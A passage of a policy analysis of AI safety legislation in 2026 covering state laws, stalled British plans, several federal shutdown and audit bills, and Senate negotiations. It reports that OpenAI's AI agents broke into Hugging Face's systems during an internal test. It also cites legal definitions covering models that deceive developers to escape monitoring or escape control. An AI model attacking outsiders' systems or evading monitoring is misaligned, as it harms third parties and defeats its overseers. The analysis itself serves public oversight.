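SB 53 does not require developers to promise to pause. A developer that writes such a promise into its framework must keep it, but can remove it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act therefore did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026.

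New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also makes frameworks compulsory and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can write further rules, which makes it more like a standing regulator than anything in SB 53. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and also requires independent audits of large developers, which the September accord leaves voluntary.

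Legislators in California and New York originally voted for stricter bills. California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before the act became law. Companies in both states must disclose more about their decisions than before, but they still make those decisions themselves.

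Even the disclosure has gaps. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach met neither condition.

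### The missing British bill

The British government has faced fewer obstacles to legislating. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won a large majority in the House of Commons, and no president can veto its bills. But the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government's AI update of September 7, 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

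A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Ministers can reject a committee's recommendation, and other members rarely get enough parliamentary time to pass a major bill. Until the government acts, UK AISI will depend on developers' willingness to let it test their models.

### Four federal proposals

Several federal proposals would go further than the state laws by letting the government stop or delay a model. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. According to a summary by BillTrack50, large developers would have to publish frameworks and undergo annual audits, and the largest would also need continuing assessments by licensed private bodies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are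 lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce could license those bodies.

This is close to the scheme Hadfield and Clark propose, but adds a check by Congress's own auditors. Under Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the licensed bodies were independent of the industry (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

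Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same month. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and an operator that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

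The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require the early government access that the June executive order left voluntary. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

Anthropic has also shared a draft bill privately with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts describes the bill in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The penalties listed for the FRONTIER Act come from a summary by PolicyRisk.

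| Proposal | Who may stop a model | On what finding | Court review and penalty | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, who can restrict development, release or internal use | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk"; a preliminary finding is enough for a provisional order | The attorney general can enforce an order in a federal court in Washington; up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations | As introduced, bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
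| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A covered incident has happened | Courts can normally review such orders; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | No override reported; Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum |
| American AI Security Act | In effect the NSA, because release generally depends on carrying out its recommendations | A review before release finds abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, which courts can normally review; no penalty reported | No override reported |
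| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, and only at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | The judge decides before the government can stop the model; no penalty reported | Overrides some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

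The FRONTIER Act would let officials act first and go to court later. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18 days because of a Commerce Department letter, and its draft would make officials persuade a judge first. The draft would also stop every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic benefits from these limits, but the Fable 5 case is a good argument for some of them, because the government never published the standard it was applying. Persuading a judge need not take long, since federal courts can issue temporary orders within a day in an emergency. The draft's narrow list of dangers would probably restrict the government more than the court requirement would.

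The fines in the FRONTIER Act are large enough to matter. A developer that ignored a provisional order for its full length of about 45 days could owe $450 million for a single continuing violation. The possibility of prison is probably the stronger deterrent for executives.

### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Alarm about the July attack on Hugging Face increased support for these bills, but none of them clearly covers it.

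The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because the secretary's power would extend to a model the developer is still training or testing. But the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill's text, on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) page, defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". An earlier draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face did nothing on that scale, so the secretary would have had to argue that hundreds of agents joining an unauthorised attack made a much worse one likely.

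If the secretary had made that case on July 20, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, a provisional order could have lasted until about September 3, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra.

The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered the breach, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents entered another company's computers, but the bill still would not cover an unreleased model. Congress could fix both problems by covering internal use and any test that affects outsiders.

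The NSA review in the American AI Security Act would have come too late to prevent the attack by OpenAI's agents. Developers would have to submit a model before releasing it, but the agents attacked earlier, during a pre-release evaluation. The review might still have helped afterwards, by letting the NSA examine the model before the public could use it.

Anthropic's draft lists cyberattacks and escaped models among the dangers that can justify a halt, which fits the breach. But the expected harm must exceed the same threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people harmed, and Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused damage or deaths on that scale. The Commerce Department would have needed evidence that the next attack could be far worse, and most of it was on OpenAI's computers.

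High thresholds make more sense for an order that shuts down a product used by millions of people than for an investigation of a near miss. Aircraft operators in the United States must report certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls, even when nobody is hurt. An AI law could similarly require developers to report every case in which a model attacked an outsider's systems, and allow a short pause while investigators look at the logs, without requiring proof that a catastrophe was near.

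### Limits on the government's own use

Bills that regulate developers do not necessarily restrict how the government uses their models. Congress can do that in the defence authorisation act, which it passes every year to set military policy. So far it has mostly asked for information. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires regular reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The same act makes it US policy to keep a human in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

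Under these provisions, Congress would learn if the Pentagon loosened the directive that OpenAI's contract cites, but the provisions wouldn't prevent the change. The chip export controls that legislators discussed in November for the next defence bill would not limit American agencies' use of AI for surveillance or weapons.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, has proposed a stronger control in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. LawAI thinks Congress should vote on AI systems that might do most of a department's work, because the Senate already votes on the people who lead departments. A president depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an illegal order because they object morally or fear prosecution. An AI system that replaced them might have neither reason to refuse, and a single system could do the work of a whole department.

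The proposal has five steps:

1. Congress lists high-risk government activities, called "Protected Use Cases", and bans the use of AI in them by default. The candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States.
2. It exempts narrow AI systems, as well as testing and development, and pays agencies to build prototypes.
3. The president sends Congress a detailed plan for a particular system, covering its safeguards, its test results, who may use it and for what.
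4. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary statute that permits only that system. The statute can expire after a set time or require regular reports.
5. Employees who wilfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, as do suppliers who wilfully help them.

Suppose the Justice Department wants a model to combine tax records, purchased location data and camera footage, pick out possible crimes and recommend prosecutions. The department may hold all the data lawfully, but a president could use the system against political opponents and ignore allies. Under the proposal, the department would have to persuade Congress before using the system, so oversight would not have to wait until somebody discovered the abuse.

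The scheme's great advantage is that deadlock in Congress would leave the ban in place, whereas now it leaves the executive free to act. It also avoids the constitutional problem in *INS v. Chadha*, because Congress would approve each system by passing a law and presenting it to the president.

LawAI accepts that Congress may be too polarised and have too little expertise to do this well. It recommends a new research office controlled by Congress, with majority, minority and shared staff. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment but stopped funding it in 1995. Even with good advice, a majority loyal to the president could approve a dangerous system, and a hostile majority could reject a useful system for political reasons.

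The list of candidates also covers only part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The entry for domestic intelligence would include the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prevent, but an autonomous weapon used abroad would need a separate entry. The president, who has the most to lose from the original ban, could also veto it.

### The objection on September 29

On September 29, while Trump was hosting the AI executives at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill immediately (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). The bill, which Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) calls the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable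 standards. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident imminently threatened national security.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

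Some of this was reasonable. The bill did not yet have a number, and Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator without a recorded vote. The Fable 5 episode had also shown how abruptly the Commerce Department could act. Cruz preferred a bill on catastrophic risks that he was negotiating with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that same morning that those talks were also at a standstill.

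The Senate never voted on Warner's bill, so the objection doesn't show that most senators opposed it. Objections weren't purely partisan either, since two weeks earlier Senator Rand Paul had blocked a kill switch bill from a fellow Republican, John Kennedy. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that a broad rule would cover search engines and medical software. He suggested a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy thought another study would cause further delay.

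Supporters of regulation also disagreed about when the government should act. Warner said that much of the Cruz and Klobuchar bill dealt with reporting incidents after they happen. "We can't wait to have an incident", he said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. Negotiators were considering letting government auditors test products themselves and letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The two sides may therefore have been closer on substance than Warner's objection suggested.

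### Votes, committees and state laws

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but the same president can still veto its bills. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so four Republicans would have to support a bill even if every Democrat did. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House.

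Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took to mean that he might not sign new rules for AI. He has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax". But some Republicans want binding rules. Senator Josh Hawley supports compulsory testing before release, and he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have asked for a vote on their bill for a federal evaluation programme.

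Many committees share responsibility for AI. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security, and the American AI Security Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence. Each committee can delay a bill or demand changes that protect its own authority.

Lieu has suggested a special House committee to consolidate work on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a public position on the proposal. Schumer's earlier attempt to coordinate policy suggests that a special forum can fail too. In *The Next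 Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write that he held nine closed meetings on AI in 2023, at which technology executives had extraordinary access to senators. Several proposed safeguards later stalled. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the closed format at the time and may overstate its effect, since Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

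Pre-emption remains the hardest part of a deal. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing models. A document from Trahan's office described the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety, objected that this would turn the states' minimum protections into a national maximum.

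Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws stand, which brings the bill closer to his position, though she had released only an outline by November 26. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. That could please Democrats but make it harder to win Trump's approval, since he wants a single national standard.

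### Depending on the companies being regulated

A government that relies on a few suppliers may hesitate to use a power to stop them, as the Pentagon's reliance on Claude suggests. If the Department of Homeland Security could order a widely used model offline, it would have to consider the agencies, hospitals and banks that had built it into their systems. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by allowing orders to slow a system down as well as to shut it off. Agencies could also reduce the risk by keeping a second supplier ready and testing the switch to it before an emergency.

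The government also depends on the companies for expertise. Congress gave CAISI no more than $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, very little for an office that is supposed to test the most advanced models of several rich companies. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

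Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman said he supported more money but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill. Private testers can help, but Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. If a law gave the Commerce Department the final decision over a model without more money and staff, officials might rely mainly on the developer's own tests, much as the FAA relied on Boeing.

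### What could pass after the elections

Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on November 18, wants to pass his kill switch bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, when bills that have not passed lapse and must be reintroduced. The 2020 aviation certification reforms are a somewhat encouraging precedent, because Congress passed them in the weeks after an election as part of a large spending bill that Trump signed. Attaching AI rules to a bill the president needs is probably the best way round a veto threat. Even when Trump vetoed a defence authorisation act in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

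But legislators had not agreed on what to attach. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that they still disagreed on the core ideas, on pre-emption and on a new Senate committee. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats could make a deal easier by aligning their proposals with the White House's March legislative framework. That framework covered subjects such as protecting children and limiting electricity costs, so a bill could follow it closely and still let developers decide when a frontier model is safe.

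Public opinion gives legislators a reason to ask for more. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress" and thinks the state laws have increased the pressure on federal legislators. If she is right, overriding those laws before a federal standard exists would remove one of Congress's main reasons to set one.
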